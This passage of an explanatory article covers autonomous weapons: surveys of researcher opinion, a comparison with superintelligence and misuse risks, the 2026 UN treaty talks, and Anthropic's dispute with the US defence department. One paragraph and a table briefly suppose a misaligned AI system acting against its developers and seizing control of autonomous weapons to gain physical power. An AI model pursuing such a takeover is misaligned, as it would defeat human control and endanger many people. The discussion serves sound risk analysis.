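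The opposition may stem partly from distrust of the military. Zhang and colleagues also asked how much people trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers in the United States gave the US military 0.73, compared with 1.56 from the American public. But distrust can't fully explain the opposition, because respondents mildly supported the logistics software, which the same military would use.

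It is also easier for researchers to say they would resign than to do it. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen employees reportedly resigned. Maven was not an autonomous weapon, and most Google employees aren't AI researchers, so this isn't a direct test of the 31% figure. But Google decided not to renew the contract, which shows that a protest can succeed without mass resignations. In the 2019 survey, 59% of researchers supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it.

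*Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine*, a 2020 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a survey of 160 AI professionals in the United States that found much less hostility to the Pentagon in general. Nearly 40% felt neutral about working on defence department projects, and 38% felt positive. The two surveys are consistent, because CSET's respondents were also more opposed to battlefield uses than to other uses.

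The evidence since then is thinner. O'Donovan and colleagues asked how governments should change AI funding in several areas. Researchers clearly favoured healthcare and education, and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. But military AI includes supply planning and battlefield medicine as well as autonomous weapons, and someone may want less military funding only because they think hospitals need the money more. The team also used 51 codes to classify answers to an open question about worries, and none is specifically about weapons. One respondent feared what "armed forces", among others, would do with quite "stupid" AI and was not worried about a rogue superintelligence, but the team coded this answer only as "malicious use".

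Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 members of the public in nine countries about military AI, but no survey of AI researchers from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the 2019 question. Researchers' opinions may have changed since 2019, when 58% strongly opposed the work. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and in 2025 Google dropped the promise not to develop AI for weapons that it had made after the Maven protest.

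### Why opposition is not a forecast

Someone can strongly oppose a weapon and still think it very unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. For example, a researcher might give autonomous weapons a 0.1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity this century, but answer −2 because she believes no machine should decide whom to kill. A colleague might put the chance at 5% but answer +1, because he expects rival countries to build the weapons anyway and thinks his own would be worse off without them. She would look far more alarmed on this scale, although his estimate is fifty times hers.

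The 2019 survey offers weak evidence that many respondents were making a moral judgement. Zhang and colleagues also asked how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage various issues carefully over the next ten years. Each person rated five of thirteen issues. Autonomous weapons were not in the overall top five, which included biased criminal justice software and the safety of self-driving cars. The evidence is weak because nearly all the issues scored about 2.5 out of 3, but autonomous weapons would probably have stood out if most researchers had expected them to cause a catastrophe.

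People can also oppose autonomous weapons on moral grounds without expecting a catastrophe. A weapon that kills a few thousand people each year may never come close to the thresholds in the forecasting tournaments, but its opponents can call it intolerable without contradicting themselves.

Broad categories also hide what experts think about specific dangers. The Delphi panel gave "weapons and cyberattacks" a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, but that category combines autonomous weapons with malware and biological weapons. Two experts could give the same total while disagreeing about how likely each danger is, as in this made-up example, which assumes the three dangers are independent.

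| | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Autonomous weapons | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 18% | 3% | 0.7% | 21% |
| Expert B | 2% | 3% | 17% | 21% |

Expert B considers autonomous weapons more than twenty times as dangerous as Expert A does, a difference that is not visible in the total. This matters for policy because a treaty on autonomous weapons would remove most of the risk that Expert B sees but hardly any of the risk that Expert A sees.

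### Beside superintelligence and misuse

| | Autonomous weapons | Rogue superintelligence | Misuse of AI by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present or future? | Limited use now | Future | Cyberattacks now, engineered pandemics possibly later |
| Capability needed | Image recognition and navigation on a cheap chip | Far beyond the best humans in most fields | From a coding agent to expert knowledge of biology |
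| Worst case | Mass killing of a chosen group, or escalation to nuclear war | Human extinction | A pandemic that kills a large part of humanity |
| Who decides to do harm? | People decide to attack, and the machine selects the target | The AI system, against its developers' wishes | People, usually including the choice of target |
| Moral or predictive objection? | Both | Almost entirely predictive | Mostly predictive |

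The last row explains much of the difference in how experts argue. Hardly anyone thinks it would be acceptable for a superintelligence to wipe out humanity, so the dispute is about whether it could happen. Nobody in these debates defends bioterrorism either, so experts argue about how much AI would help terrorists. But people can agree on every fact about autonomous weapons and still disagree about whether they are acceptable. A perfect safety record would satisfy Arkin but not someone who thinks a human must take responsibility for each killing.

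The worst cases in separate columns are also connected. An autonomous weapon can't plan a takeover, but a dictator with an army of them would not need soldiers who might refuse orders. A misaligned AI system that gained control of such an army would have the physical power that critics of the takeover argument say AI lacks. Researchers could therefore consider autonomous weapons a minor danger in themselves but an important step in another scenario. Surveys rarely capture this connection. For example, the "war" scenario in the 2020 survey of safety researchers required deliberate human action as the immediate cause, which excludes a war that automated systems start by accident.

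Estimates of timing also differ. Forecasts for superintelligence depend on when researchers solve hard technical problems, whereas the technology for simple autonomous weapons already exists, so their spread depends more on what armies buy and governments permit.

### The treaty talks

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but countries have not agreed on specific prohibitions.

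In early September 2026, the convention's expert group agreed on a text containing elements of a possible agreement, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text left open whether that agreement would be binding. In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiations. Such resolutions are not binding, which may be why this one had wider support than a binding treaty. According to InfoCom, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

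The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed that negotiations begin. Several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning on 21 November. Some would not accept "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

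The expert group now has two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its proposal would ban a drone that hunts for people but could allow a gun that shoots down missiles, with limits on its use. The coalition Stop Killer Robots makes similar demands.

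A narrow ban might win more support than a general one, but it would be hard to verify. A software update can turn a piloted drone into one that finds its own targets, so inspectors can't count autonomous weapons the way they count missiles. Some observers and former military officers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single country could block a treaty. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines came about this way, and the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons is likewise possible without the major military powers, but it would not directly bind the countries best able to build the weapons in large numbers.

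### Anthropic and the US defence department

Companies that supply AI can also set limits. In February 2026, the US defence department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

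Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to control them. He did not call such weapons wrong in principle, so his objection would disappear if the systems became reliable enough. The ICRC also worries about unpredictable weapons, but it holds that machines should never make life-and-death decisions, however good the technology becomes.

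The restriction also has little to do with drones like the one in Zaporizhzhia, which need only a small image-recognition program. A large language model would be more useful for analysing intelligence, proposing targets and coordinating many weapons at once. A supplier's refusal could slow the development of those more capable systems, but it would not stop an army from building simple drones.
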